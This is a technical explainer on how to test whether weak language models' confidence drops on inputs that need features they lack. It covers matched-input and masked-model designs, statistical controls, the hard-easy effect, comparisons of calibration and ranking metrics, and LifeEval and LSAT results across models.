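An experiment needs a version of the claim that could turn out false. "Weak models are less confident on hard inputs" is too loose, since some definition of "hard" will nearly always make it true. A stricter version is that a weak model's confidence, measured by a signal chosen in advance, is lower on inputs that need a hard feature than on otherwise similar inputs that don't. Finding similar inputs is difficult because hard inputs also tend to be longer, more oddly worded and more often mislabelled, and any of these could change the model's confidence or distort the comparison.

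### Editing the input

The strongest design compares two versions of the same input that differ in only one way. Both versions have the same topic and format, so neither topic nor format can explain a difference in confidence.

Suppose the input is "A dreadful film whose two hours felt like four". Replacing "dreadful" with "recent" removes the easy cue and leaves a hard-only review of the same length. If the claim is true, the weak model's confidence should fall. But confidence might also fall because the edit made the text slightly unnatural, so the experimenter should also make a comparable edit that leaves the cue alone, such as changing "film" to "picture".

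Replacing "dreadful" with "superb" adds a misleading cue. Classifying the review still requires the hard feature, so the claim again predicts low confidence. But the invariance argument implies that a model that detects only "superb" should be as confident as it is about a sincere rave. The claim is most likely to fail on such inputs, and an experiment that only removes cues would not test them.

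Changing "felt like four" to "felt like one" reverses only the hard feature. A model that can't use this feature should respond almost identically to both versions. If the model's probabilities move towards the new right answer, it can use the feature and is the wrong model for the test.

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) used matched pairs to study misleading text. The benchmark has 60 graduate microeconomics problems, each with and without a passage that looks relevant but isn't needed. Both versions have the same correct answer, so neither the subject nor a faulty answer key can explain a difference between them. Across 38 language models, the passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, yet on average the models rated the problems as easier with the passage than without it.

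A difficulty rating isn't the same as confidence in an answer. The models could also solve many of the problems without the passage, so they didn't necessarily lack a feature. The passage added a median of 37 words to problems with a median length of 226. The design doesn't include a control with an equally long but harmless addition, which would show how much of the damage came from the extra text alone.

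Another option is to vary difficulty by changing a number in the question. Michael and colleagues did this in LifeEval, which gives a model a person's sex and current age and asks it to guess the person's age at death. The model also states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the best success rate anyone could achieve, so no human or model has to judge which questions are hard. Length and topic barely change between questions. But a one-year window is hard because death is unpredictable, and a stronger model couldn't do much better. LifeEval therefore tests whether confidence responds to difficulty, but not whether it responds to a missing feature.

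### Changing the model

An experimenter can also keep the test inputs the same and prevent the model from learning the hard feature. The experimenter trains two copies of the same network on the same data, except that for one copy the hard feature is scrambled so that it no longer predicts the answer. Both copies then get identical test inputs. Length, strange wording and wrong answer keys are the same for both, so they can't by themselves explain why one copy is less confident. The claim predicts that the copy trained on the scrambled feature will be less confident on hard-only inputs and about equally confident on inputs with a reliable easy cue.

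Scrambling the feature works better here than deleting it. If the feature is absent in training but present in the test, the masked copy's weights for it are untrained and can raise or lower its confidence. Scrambling avoids this because the feature still appears in training.

Testing models of increasing size is easier with ordinary text. If small models are unsure about an input because they lack a feature, confidence should rise at roughly the model size where accuracy does. Accuracy shouldn't rise like this on inputs with no clear answer, so comparing sizes helps rule out ambiguity as the cause of the low confidence.

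However, model size affects many things, including a model's general confidence. On LifeEval, Llama 3.1 8B had an average stated confidence of 59.9% and a score of 48.4%. The 70B version scored 53.5%, but its average stated confidence was 72.0%, well above the average ceiling of 56.8% for these questions. A researcher who compared the two models' confidence on hard questions would mostly be measuring this general shift. It is better to calculate the gap in each model's confidence between easy and hard questions, then compare the gaps.

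### Observing, and judging by usefulness

Most studies of language models correlate a confidence signal with a difficulty label on existing questions, without changing the inputs or the models. With enough questions, this can rule out coincidence but not a common cause. In the mathematics experiments by Bao and colleagues, solution length in tokens tracked population difficulty about as well as disagreement across rewordings did. Longer solutions leave more room for mistakes, which could make answers disagree whether or not the model lacks a feature. Observational studies do have the advantage of using real inputs, whereas edited inputs may be unlike any that a model receives in use.

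The weakest evidence comes from using confidence for a particular purpose and checking whether the outcome improves. An improvement shows only that confidence is useful for that purpose. Shin and colleagues' strong models, for example, may have improved because they received cleaner labels, regardless of what the weak model's low confidence meant. A failure is just as hard to interpret, because confidence could identify every hard-only input and still not help with deferral if the stronger model also fails on those inputs.

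### Controls

Leaving the tested model out of the group that defines difficulty, as Bao and colleagues do, can matter a great deal. Suppose 100 questions are equally hard for the seven other models. Adding the tested model's answers would split the questions into two difficulty levels, those it got right and those it got wrong, so the tested model's difficulty AUROC would equal its correctness AUROC. Leaving out closely related models as well would be safer. Bao and colleagues' group of eight includes Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B, so when they test one of these, the other still helps to define difficulty, and the two may make many of the same mistakes.

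Another control is to compare only questions the model answered correctly, which removes any signal that only detects its errors. In the earlier example with 100 questions, the weak model gets all 50 easy ones right and 25 of the 50 hard ones right by luck. Confidence of 1.0 on right answers and 0.5 on wrong ones would detect errors perfectly, and its difficulty AUROC would be 0.75 over all the questions but 0.5 among the 75 right answers. If confidence instead depended only on whether a question was easy or hard, the difficulty AUROC would be 1.0 in both cases. This control is conservative on real questions, because the hard questions a model gets right are often the ones it found easier.

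The way researchers choose questions also matters. In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) compared studies of people answering general-knowledge questions. Some studies drew their questions at random from a defined set, such as pairs of German cities, and others used questions picked by the researchers. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 72% on the random questions and 64% on the picked ones. Juslin and colleagues argue that question writers favour surprising facts, for which a normally reliable cue points the wrong way. Clark and colleagues' Challenge set may have a similar bias, since it consists of questions that two cue-based solvers missed. Testing on such a set could make confidence look less responsive to difficulty than it is on ordinary exam questions.

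Critics had objected that the random questions were easier. Among sets with accuracy below 70%, Juslin and colleagues matched picked and random sets whose accuracy was the same to two decimal places. Overconfidence was still 10 percentage points for the picked sets and 5 for the random ones. Comparisons of rules for selecting training data need the same kind of matching. If one rule's labels are 90% correct and another's are 80% correct, a better strong model from the first rule doesn't show that the rule found more useful features.

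Trying many confidence thresholds on the test data and reporting the best will give a flattering result by luck, so the threshold should be chosen on separate data. Bao and colleagues chose deferral thresholds on 30 questions per dataset and tested them on 70 others. Thirty questions is a small sample, and with Phi-4 as the weak model, their rule deferred only 13.6% of the test questions against a target of 20%.

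Answer format can affect measured confidence even when difficulty stays the same. The largest class probability can fall to 0.2 with five options but only to 0.5 with two, so a hard set with more options will tend to show lower confidence. Bao and colleagues count unreadable answers as disagreements, which stops blank answers from being counted as consistent. But a long solution that hits the output limit may never reach an answer, and this can be mistaken for low confidence. Researchers should report unreadable answers separately, compare questions of similar length, and recheck the answer keys of questions labelled hard, since wrong keys tend to be more common there.

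### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists encountered a related statistical problem decades before language models. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes 16 experiments in which people chose between two answers and stated how sure they were. Across the experiments, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff drew attention to this pattern, now called the hard-easy effect, in a 1977 paper.

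A model can show the hard-easy effect whether or not its confidence falls on hard questions. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. The first has an average confidence of 0.85 on easy questions and 0.65 on hard ones, and the second averages 0.75 on both. Both show the hard-easy effect because they are underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, but only the first model's confidence falls on hard questions.

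The first model's figures are what one would expect if confidence were a noisy signal of accuracy. Erev et al. (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and found that the same data could show either bias, depending on the method of analysis. They reproduced both biases with a model that adds random error to people's true judgments. This is regression to the mean, in which confidence that only partly follows accuracy varies less than accuracy does, so it is too low where accuracy is high and too high where accuracy is low. The ends of the scale add to the effect, because error can only lower the confidence of someone who is certain and can only raise the confidence of someone guessing between two options above 50%.

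The effect can appear even if confidence contains no noise. Juslin and colleagues give an example with four sets of questions. True accuracy and confidence are both 75% on every set, but by chance, measured accuracy is 80% on two sets and 70% on the other two. The 70% sets look hard and overconfident, and the 80% sets look easy and underconfident, because the same chance error affects the measures of both difficulty and overconfidence.

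To correct for this, they used half of the questions to estimate accuracy and the other half to estimate overconfidence. They also corrected for errors at the ends of the scale. In 17 samples from their own laboratory, a set with 10 points lower accuracy showed about 6 points more overconfidence before these corrections. After both corrections, the difference was 2 points, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. They warn that each correction rests on assumptions and that the errors may add up.

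Merkle proves in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* that the hard-easy effect appears whenever average confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. This condition holds for nearly any realistic judge, including one who is perfectly calibrated on every question and one who rushes through the test and gives arbitrary numbers. Researchers who find the effect in a language model therefore learn almost nothing about how its confidence works.

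Labelling difficulty independently of participants' answers removes the part of the effect that comes from lucky scores. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) acknowledged that their 1977 method had exaggerated the effect by labelling questions hard when the participants themselves had missed them. In 1980 they wrote 500 questions that each compared two numbers, such as the populations of Las Vegas and Miami, and labelled a question hard if the larger number was less than about 1.84 times the smaller. Participants got 81.4% of the easy questions right and 57.8% of the hard ones.

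The hard-easy effect remained, but the design also let Lichtenstein and Fischhoff measure something more useful, each person's fall in confidence divided by their fall in accuracy. The average ratio was 0.37 for untrained participants and 0.60 for eight experts on the subject, including the two researchers. Every ratio was between 0 and 1, so everyone was less confident on the hard questions, but their confidence fell less than their accuracy. Someone testing a weak model should likewise compare its confidence, not its overconfidence, on hard and easy inputs. Independent labels can still be wrong, and mixing easy inputs into the hard group shrinks the confidence gap, so a small gap might only mean that the labels are poor.

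### A protocol for a small language model

The following experiment combines edited inputs with masked and larger models. It uses short invented stories about whether someone liked a film.

Each story contains a chain of opinions, such as "Ana disagreed with Ben. Ben agreed with Cleo", which continues to Hal, who liked or disliked the film. The model must answer whether Ana liked it. Each disagreement reverses the answer, so the hard feature is whether the number of disagreements is odd or even. Two more sentences follow the chain. In an overlap story, one is an easy cue, such as "Ana left before the end", which points to the right answer 95% of the time, and the other is neutral, such as "Ana went on a Tuesday". A hard-only story has two neutral sentences of similar length, so the model has seen every type of sentence before.

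The weak model is Qwen3-0.6B and the strong one is Qwen3-14B, with the 1.7B, 4B and 8B versions in between. All five train on 20,000 stories with correct answers, balanced between yes and no, and must answer in one word without written reasoning. 60% of the stories are overlap and 30% are hard-only. The other 10% have no cue and a broken chain. In these, Hal hasn't seen the film and a coin flip sets the label. A second copy of the 14B model trains on stories in which "agreed" and "disagreed" have been scrambled, so the chain no longer predicts the label. Each model is trained five times from different random seeds.

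Pilot runs determine how long the chain should be. On 1,000 hard-only stories, the weak model should score between about 47% and 53%, which is consistent with guessing, and the strong model should score above 95%. If no chain length produces both results, the experiment needs a different hard feature.

The main test uses 1,000 new stories in five versions each. The signal, fixed in advance, is the largest class probability. With two options and a one-word answer, entropy and agreement among repeated samples would add no independent evidence. If the weak model makes the best use of the cue and the strong one has learned the chain, confidence should look roughly like this:

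| Version of the story | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct cue, intact chain | 0.95 | Near 1 |
| No cue, intact chain | 0.50 | Near 1 |
| No cue, one link reversed | 0.50 | Near 1, for the opposite answer |
| Misleading cue, intact chain | 0.95 | Near 1 |
| No cue, broken chain | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For each story, the experimenter calculates the drop in confidence by subtracting the model's confidence without a cue from its confidence with a correct cue. The ideal drop for the weak model is 0.45. A reasonable rule, set beforehand, would count an average drop of at least 0.2 in every training run as support for the claim and a drop below 0.05 as a refutation. The rule would apply only if the weak model is guessing on the hard-only stories. The masked 14B model should show a similar drop, and the ordinary 14B model should show hardly any. If the ordinary model's confidence drops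 just as much even though it answers correctly, something other than the missing feature is lowering confidence.

A misleading cue is a harder test than no cue. If the weak model is as confident with a misleading cue as with a correct one, the claim is false for such inputs, even if the model's confidence fell when there was no cue. Equal confidence on intact and broken chains would show that low confidence can't identify the stories on which a stronger model would help. It would then be worth retraining the weak model without cue-free stories to see whether its confidence still falls on a kind of input it never saw in training.

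Invented stories can't show how often real inputs have misleading cues, so the experimenter could also train the same base models on four-option science questions and test them on a random sample of others with rechecked answer keys. Leaving out the copy under test, a question would count as hard if the 14B model gets it right and most of the 0.6B copies get it wrong, and as easy if the 14B model and most of the copies get it right. The experimenter would compare confidence on hard and easy questions of similar length, first using all questions and then only those the tested copy answered correctly. If confidence falls on the stories but not on the science questions, misleading cues are one likely reason. The experimenter could test this explanation by editing the cues out of a few hundred hard questions.

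## Which measurements show that confidence tracks difficulty?

Researchers can summarize the confidence scores and difficulty labels from an experiment in many ways, and the summaries can disagree. For example, three hypothetical models might each get 90 of 100 easy questions and 50 of 100 hard ones right, and differ only in their confidence. Model P assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every question. Model Q assigns 0.99 to easy questions and 0.90 to hard ones. Model R assigns 0.9 to easy questions and 0.5 to hard ones, which are its true success rates.

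| Measure | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correctness AUROC | 0.5 | 0.738 | 0.738 |
| Spearman correlation with difficulty | undefined | −1 | −1 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.245 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.254 | 0.170 |
| Overconfidence on easy / hard questions | −0.20 / +0.20 | +0.09 / +0.40 | 0 / 0 |
| Error rate in the most confident half | 30% | 10% | 10% |

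No single row of the table shows whether a model's confidence responds to difficulty by the right amount. Calibration error can't distinguish P, whose confidence carries no information about difficulty, from R, whose confidence carries all of it. Difficulty AUROC can't distinguish R from Q, which is 90% confident on questions it gets right half the time.

### Ranking

Difficulty AUROC compares every easy question with every hard one. If c is confidence,

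difficulty AUROC = P(c_easy > c_hard) + ½ P(c_easy = c_hard).

For Q and R, the easy question has the higher confidence in all 10,000 comparisons. For P, every comparison is a tie. The size of the gap doesn't affect the score, so a model with confidence 0.901 on easy questions and 0.900 on hard ones would also score 1.0.

Correctness AUROC uses the same formula with right and wrong answers in place of easy and hard questions. Q and R each have 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones, which makes 8,400 pairs:

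- In 90 × 50 = 4,500 pairs, the right answer is to an easy question and the wrong one to a hard question, so the right answer has higher confidence.
- In 90 × 10 + 50 × 50 = 3,400 pairs, both questions are easy or both are hard. These are ties and count as 1,700.
- In 50 × 10 = 500 pairs, the wrong answer has higher confidence.

The AUROC is (4,500 + 1,700) / 8,400 = 0.738, the best score possible for a model that knows only whether a question is easy or hard. *Risk prediction for individual patients* (Van Dalen, 2026) demonstrated the same limit by simulating 100,000 patients whose risk scores were exactly right. The AUROC was 0.67 when the risks followed a bell curve and 0.93 when most were near 0 or 1. A correctness AUROC can therefore be low because of the mix of questions rather than a fault in the confidence.

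A high AUROC doesn't show that a model's confidence values are well calibrated. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) points out that a model could have a perfect AUROC even if its confidence never exceeded 0.001. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports a milder case, a model with a correctness AUROC of 0.811 and a calibration error of 0.331.

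For difficulty with many levels, Spearman's correlation compares each question's rank by difficulty with its rank by confidence. If d is the difference between the two ranks and there are n questions without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose five questions, from easiest to hardest, get confidence 0.95, 0.90, 0.92, 0.70 and 0.60. Their confidence ranks, with 1 as the lowest, are 5, 3, 4, 2 and 1. The squared differences from the difficulty ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 add up to 38, so Spearman's ρ = −0.9. Like the AUROCs, ρ doesn't depend on how far confidence falls. It can also be strongly negative even if confidence rises again on the few hardest questions.

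*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure, the C-index. It is the fraction of question pairs in which a model's average confidence is higher on the easier question, counting ties as half and including only pairs on which the model's success rate differs. With only two difficulty levels, the C-index is the difficulty AUROC.

### The size of the numbers

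Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|.

Q's calibration error is 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.99| + 0.5 × |0.50 − 0.90| = 0.245. P has a single bin with accuracy and confidence both at 0.7, so its error is zero. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) objects to calibration as the main test of confidence partly because any model can pass it by always stating its overall accuracy.

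The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model gives confidence p to a group of answers and a share q of them are right. Their average squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows how averaging this over all groups, with w as each group's share of the answers and ȳ as overall accuracy, gives

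Brier = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

The first term is miscalibration. The second, called resolution, is how much accuracy varies between confidence values. The third depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.21 for all three models.

| Model | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Q | 0.084 | 0.040 | 0.254 |
| R | 0 | 0.040 | 0.170 |

P has a better Brier score than Q because Q's overconfidence worsens its score more than its resolution improves it. Comparing only the total scores would therefore favor P, even though P can't tell easy questions from hard ones. P's score is 0.04 worse than R's, and this gap is P's grouping loss. Resolution also doesn't show whether confidence is higher on easy questions or hard ones. A model with confidence 0.5 on easy questions and 0.9 on hard ones would have the same resolution as R.

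Overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, shows which way confidence moves as inputs get harder if researchers calculate it at each difficulty level. Its slope is the change in overconfidence divided by the change in difficulty. With the error rate as the measure of difficulty, the slope is 0.4 / 0.4 = 1 for P, 0.31 / 0.4 = 0.78 for Q and 0 for R. One minus the slope is then the fall in confidence for each point of lost accuracy, which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff calculated for people.

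Michael and colleagues calculated the slope of overconfidence against difficulty on LifeEval, defining difficulty as one minus the best achievable score. The slope was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3 and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1. Claude Haiku 3's guesses were nearly as good as the life tables allow, so its stated confidence must have hardly changed with difficulty. A positive slope is the hard-easy effect, so it doesn't by itself show that confidence fails to fall.

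### Choosing a threshold

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the answers a model keeps (risk) against the share it keeps (coverage), when it keeps its most confident answers first. Q and R have a risk of 10% at 50% coverage and 30% at full coverage. P's risk is about 30% at any coverage, because it in effect keeps answers at random.

The area under the curve (AURC) averages risk over all levels of coverage. It is 0.161 for Q and R and 0.300 for P, where lower is better. But a model that makes many errors has a high AURC however good its ranking is, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) explains. That paper therefore uses a relative version:

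relative AURC = (AURC − AURC_best) / (AURC_random − AURC_best).

A score of 0 means a perfect ranking and 1 means a random one. At a 30% error rate, the best possible AURC is 0.050, so Q and R both score 0.44.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) raises a different objection, that AURC gives too much weight to errors among the most confident answers. A single such error raises the risk at every higher coverage, and by a lot where the model has kept only a few answers. The paper proposes dividing the number of errors a model keeps by the number of all its inputs instead of the number of answers it keeps. This change altered the ranking of confidence methods on five of six datasets. Neither version shows why the rejected answers were wrong.

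AUROC isn't a reliable substitute for these curves. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), one confidence score beat a similar one on all ten test sets when judged by how well rejecting answers removes errors. But the AUROC differences between the two scores were small and went in both directions.

If low confidence is used to flag inputs as hard, precision is the share of flagged inputs that are hard, and recall is the share of hard inputs that are flagged. With a threshold of 0.75, R's flag has a precision and recall of 1. P's flag marks every input, which gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, and Q's marks none. With a threshold of 0.95, Q's flag is perfect and R's marks every input. Precision and recall depend on both the confidence signal and the threshold, so a poor result may come from either.

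### What recalibration can repair

Replacing 0.99 with 0.9 and 0.90 with 0.5 turns Q into R. This removes the whole calibration error but leaves both AUROCs unchanged, because the scores stay in the same order. Recalibration can't turn P into R, because P has only one score.

Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, used temperature scaling to cut an image classifier's calibration error on ImageNet from 0.262 to 0.030. Temperature scaling divides all of an input's class scores by the same number before converting them to probabilities. This can change the ranking of inputs by confidence, as *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* points out, although Hao, Lu and colleagues write that it doesn't. For example, class scores of 3, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 0.91, and scores of 2, 0 and −10 give 0.88. Dividing the scores by 2 changes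 the confidences to 0.69 and 0.73, which reverses their order. The order can't reverse when there are only two classes.

Other methods destroy information by merging scores. Histogram binning, for example, replaces every probability in a bin with the bin's observed frequency. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) reexamined a study that had recommended applying histogram binning to each class separately. On CIFAR-10, this per-class binning reduced calibration error by 86%, which would look like a success if reported alone, but the Brier score more than doubled and accuracy fell from 95% to 89%.

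The difficulty of the data used for recalibration also matters. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) recalibrated language models acting as judges. A correction fitted on hard items cut the log loss on easy ones from 4.92 to 0.075, while one fitted on easy items cut the loss on hard ones from 3.49 to 0.49.

### Bins and the share of hard questions

Wide bins can hide errors in calibration. Suppose a fourth model has its confidence backwards, with 0.6 on the easy questions and 0.8 on the hard ones. In a single bin from 0.5 to 1, its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so its calibration error is zero. With a separate bin for each confidence level, the error is 0.3. Bins with very few answers can show errors where the model has none. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at confidence 0.7, their accuracy will miss 0.7 by about 0.11 on average, by chance.

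On real data, the choice of bins can have a modest effect on measured calibration error. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports errors from 0.133 to 0.156 for the same answers under five binning rules, and the ranking of the methods it compares doesn't change. Stated percentages are more sensitive to binning because they cluster on a few values. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), GPT-5.2's calibration error on MMLU differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) describes a method that avoids choosing bins by fitting a curve of accuracy against confidence that can only rise or stay level. Long level stretches show where differences in confidence don't correspond to differences in accuracy.

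Changing the share of hard questions can reverse a comparison between models. With 180 easy questions and 20 hard ones, the models' accuracy rises to 86%. P's calibration error rises from 0 to 0.16, while Q's falls from 0.245 to 0.121, so Q is now better calibrated than P. R's correctness AUROC drops from 0.738 to 0.65, although its confidence is still exactly right. Difficulty AUROC doesn't change, because it depends only on how confidence is distributed within each group.

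The precision of a flag for hard inputs depends on how common hard inputs are. A flag that marks 80% of hard inputs and 10% of easy ones has a precision of 0.89 when half the inputs are hard, but only 0.47 when a tenth are. Test sets often contain a larger share of hard inputs than a model receives in use, which makes such flags look more precise than they will be in use.

### What pooled figures hide

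P's calibration error is zero because underconfidence on easy questions cancels overconfidence on hard ones. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for predictions of whether an AI agent will complete its task. The overall calibration gaps were 0.017 for predictions of success and 0.042 for predictions of failure, but in three subgroups the gap was between 0.105 and 0.142.

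Pooling affects correctness AUROC differently, by giving credit for difficulty. R's confidence is the same on all hard questions, so among those questions its correctness AUROC is 0.5, and the same is true among the easy ones. Its 0.738 comes entirely from comparisons between the groups. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses this as

pooled AUROC = λ × within-group AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-group AUROC,

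where λ is the share of right-wrong pairs that come from the same group. For R, this is 0.405 × 0.5 + 0.595 × 0.9 = 0.738.

Bulut groups many attempts at each maths problem. Earlier researchers had reported that a model's internal activations predict early on whether an attempt will succeed. Bulut reconstructed one such predictor using only the first four tokens of each attempt. Its AUROC was 0.849 when attempts at all problems were pooled, but 0.496, about chance, when attempts at the same problem were compared. The predictor had apparently learned which problems were hard, but not which attempts were going well. On 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a measure of difficulty that used no information from the attempt's text reached a pooled AUROC of 0.873.

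Zhou and colleagues tested four confidence signals based on token probabilities in five models, and every signal was better at ranking questions by difficulty than at picking out right answers to the same question. This is a failure for someone choosing between several answers to one question, but it is close to what someone looking for hard questions wants.

According to *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026), pooling several datasets can reverse the order of two confidence methods. Pooling several models can also mislead. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), a predictor that assigned every task the same difficulty still had an AUROC of 0.715, because its score also included each model's ability. *LPDS* (2026), a study of reworded maths problems, avoids such errors by calculating the AUROC separately for each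 problem template and then averaging the results, weighted by the number of right-wrong pairs. The same method works when inputs are grouped by difficulty level instead of by template.

Matta and colleagues compare individual questions instead of groups. They took questions that require two steps and gave the model a second version with the first step already answered, which can't be harder. They measured confidence by agreement among 16 samples from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Confidence was lower on the easier version for 31% of the questions, though some of these reversals must be noise, since 16 samples give only a rough estimate. When the model stated its confidence as a percentage instead, the rate of reversals was 4.9%. This was mainly because nearly all the percentages were close to 100%, so a low rate of reversals doesn't prove that confidence responds to difficulty.

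### What a study should report

Researchers disagree about which measure deserves priority. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent model families and want every benchmark to include them. They consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it doesn't show whether the numbers are meaningful. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC because stated percentages are often on the wrong scale even when they put answers in a sensible order. Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different uses:

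| Question | Suitable measures |
|---|---|
| Is confidence lower on hard inputs? | Mean confidence in each group, difficulty AUROC |
| Does it keep falling as difficulty rises? | Mean confidence at each level, Spearman correlation |
| Which of a weak model's labels should a strong model learn from? | Correctness AUROC, error rate at the planned coverage |
| Which inputs should the weak model pass on? | Risk-coverage curve, precision and recall at the planned threshold |
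| Can a user take a stated 80% at face value? | Overconfidence at each level, calibration error |

At a minimum, a study of confidence and difficulty should report the number of inputs, accuracy and mean confidence at each difficulty level. It should also report the difficulty AUROC, the correctness AUROC overall and within each level, and the Brier score with its three terms. These figures would separate P, Q and R, and most can be computed from data the experiment has already collected. If the study also reports calibration error, it should state the binning rule.

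A study that measures whether confidence tracks difficulty should explain who or what graded the answers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) found that the ranking of confidence methods changed with the automatic grader. Graders' mistakes and confidence can both depend on answer length, which makes some methods look better than they are.

Each figure needs a confidence interval calculated with the question as the unit, not the answer. Suppose a model answers 100 hard questions ten times each, gives the same answer to a question every time, and gets half the questions right. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives an accuracy of 50% ± 3 points, but the correct margin is ± 10 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for related questions made the standard error three times larger on DROP, a reading test with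 many questions per passage.

The simplest way to calculate a 95% interval for an AUROC is a clustered bootstrap. The researcher draws questions at random with replacement, keeping each question's versions and answers together, recalculates the AUROC, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. In the film-story experiment, the unit would be the story with its five versions. To compare two models, the researcher should use the same draws for both and calculate the interval for the difference. Sharing the draws usually makes this interval narrower, because the same questions tend to be hard for both models. These intervals don't include variation between training runs, so the researcher should report each run's results separately.

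AUROCs from small groups of questions need extra care. The rheumatology study reports a correctness AUROC only when a model has at least five right and five wrong answers, which is a low minimum. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against normal-approximation confidence intervals with fewer than a few hundred questions, and recommends a Bayesian model for clustered questions. A single difficulty level will often have fewer than a few hundred questions, and a good model will make few mistakes on the easy levels.

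## Does language models' confidence fall on harder questions?

Language models usually express less confidence on harder questions, but many models' confidence falls much less than their accuracy. How far confidence falls depends on the model, and at least as much on which confidence signal is measured.

### A test with known difficulty

The clearest numbers come from LifeEval, the age-at-death test in which life tables set the best achievable success rate. Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance and asked 11 models 808 of these questions. When a guess had to fall within 20 years of the truth, the models' average stated confidence was 80.5% and their actual chance of success was 92.0%. When it had to fall within one year, their confidence was 34.2% and their chance of success was 9.6%. Confidence fell by about 46 percentage points, while the chance of success fell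 by about 82.

The average combines models that differ widely in their slope of overconfidence against difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence fell as fast as the chance of success, and a slope of 1 means that it didn't change. The slope averaged 0.168 for five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.732 for six "chat" models. It was 0.941 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3. Each of these two models had about the same confidence whether its answer had to be within one year or 20 years of the correct one.

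One chat model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a slope of only 0.192. Without it, the chat average would be 0.84.

Some reasoning models also had the advantage of having memorized the public life tables, which let them calculate their chance of success. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check every model's explanations for signs of this. It found strong evidence in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from OpenAI's o3, but in no more than 0.3% of those from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. On answers without such evidence, the two Claude models still had slopes of 0.177 and 0.264, so memorized tables can't explain the whole difference. The other three reasoning models had at most 45 such answers each, too few to support a firm conclusion.

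### Questions that only stronger models can answer

LifeEval can't show how a weak model behaves on questions that a stronger one could answer. The logic puzzles that Michael and colleagues used from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, come closer to showing this. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 solved 95% to 97% of the 86 puzzles, while five of the chat models solved 29% to 38%. The table compares those five models' results on the puzzles and on SciQ, a set of fairly easy science questions.

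| Model | SciQ: right | SciQ: confidence | LSAT puzzles: right | LSAT puzzles: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 95% | 34% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95% | 95% | 38% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 92% | 36% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97% | 87% | 35% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 94% | 84% | 29% | 67% |

The accuracy of the Llama models and GPT-4o fell by around 60 points, but their confidence fell by only 5 or 6. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Haiku 3 became much less confident, though perhaps not because the puzzles were too hard for them. Claude Haiku 3 had the same average confidence, 67%, on SAT reading questions, and it got 88% of those right. The long passages may have lowered its confidence.

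It is also unclear whether the chat models lacked a feature. DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model as V3, so V3 may have failed because it didn't reason for long enough.

Confidence can follow difficulty more closely when the question format stays fixed. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) used one template, "Name one X that satisfies Y", in six subject areas. There, Llama 3.1 70B was more confident in the areas where it was more accurate, although its slope on LifeEval was 0.874.

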